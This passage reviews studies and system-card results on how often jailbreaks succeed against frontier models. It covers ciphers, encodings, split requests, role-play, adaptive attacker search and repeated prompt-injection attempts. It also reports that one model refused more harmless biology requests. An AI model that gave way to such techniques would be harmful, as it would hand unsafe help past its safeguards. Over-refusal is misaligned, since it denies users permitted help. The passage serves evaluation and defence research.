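The six fixed disguises included ciphers, a standard text encoding, split requests and role-play. They succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, in 46,956 attempts on each. Together they worked on at most about 1% of the requests on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. These models look much stronger than Llama-3.1-8B with SAGE, where single encoded attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time, although the encodings, requests and judges all differed.

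Franco's evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion that disguise alone no longer works against frontier models. Developers have known about the standard encoding for years, and an attacker could devise a new one. The study also made only one attempt with each disguise. At the measured rates, a hundred independent attempts per request could succeed on 0.2% to 16% of requests on Opus 4.8, and on 0.04% to 4% on Fable 5.

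Adaptive search was far more successful. An attacking model wrote several versions of a request, kept the promising ones and refined them for up to three rounds. Most successes came early, as one would expect if some requests are much easier to get past the model than others.

Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from declining to reply. It responded to only 56% of the prompts in the persuasion and search tests, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the search prompts that got a response, the attack success rates were much closer, at 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Declining to reply doesn't explain the persuasion results, where Fable 5.1 still did far worse. A newer version isn't necessarily more resistant, though the size of the difference is uncertain because Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1.

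OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is a reasoning model with additional training against jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the fixed prompts in these tests came from attacking models instructed to defeat earlier GPT models. Such prompts probably make an older model look worse than new attacks would. To test whether Astra's resistance generalizes, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that was not used in training.

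The system card also includes a test with repeated attempts. An attacker converses with the model and adjusts its strategy, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. The pass rate is therefore one minus coverage. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those used in training.

The most specific figures for repeated attempts concern prompt injections (hidden instructions). The security company Gray Swan estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios on average with Astra, down from 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's internal test of a similar threat, which scored each attempt separately, found 99.79% resistance. The two tests used different attacks, but an operator who saw only OpenAI's figure might expect a persistent attacker to succeed much less often than Gray Swan estimated.

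Astra refused harmful requests more reliably, but it also refused harmless biology requests slightly more often. The share of safe responses to the most severe requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. In a separate SecureBio test with safeguards active, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2%, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

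OpenAI's own searches found further jailbreaks that got help developing software exploits, and the company then added countermeasures. Four outside organizations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which consider how much prohibited help an attack unlocks and how well the model still performs. These criteria work for finding serious, reusable attacks, but they can exclude an attack that produces one harmful answer after many failures.

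None of these evaluations reports coverage for repeated attempts at the same encoded request on a frontier model. Zhang and colleagues reported it for smaller models. Outside researchers face practical obstacles to running this test on frontier models, which Biroli left out because the experiments would have required too much computation and violated the providers' terms of service. Developers have neither problem. A test with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests needs 10,000 responses, while one part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours.
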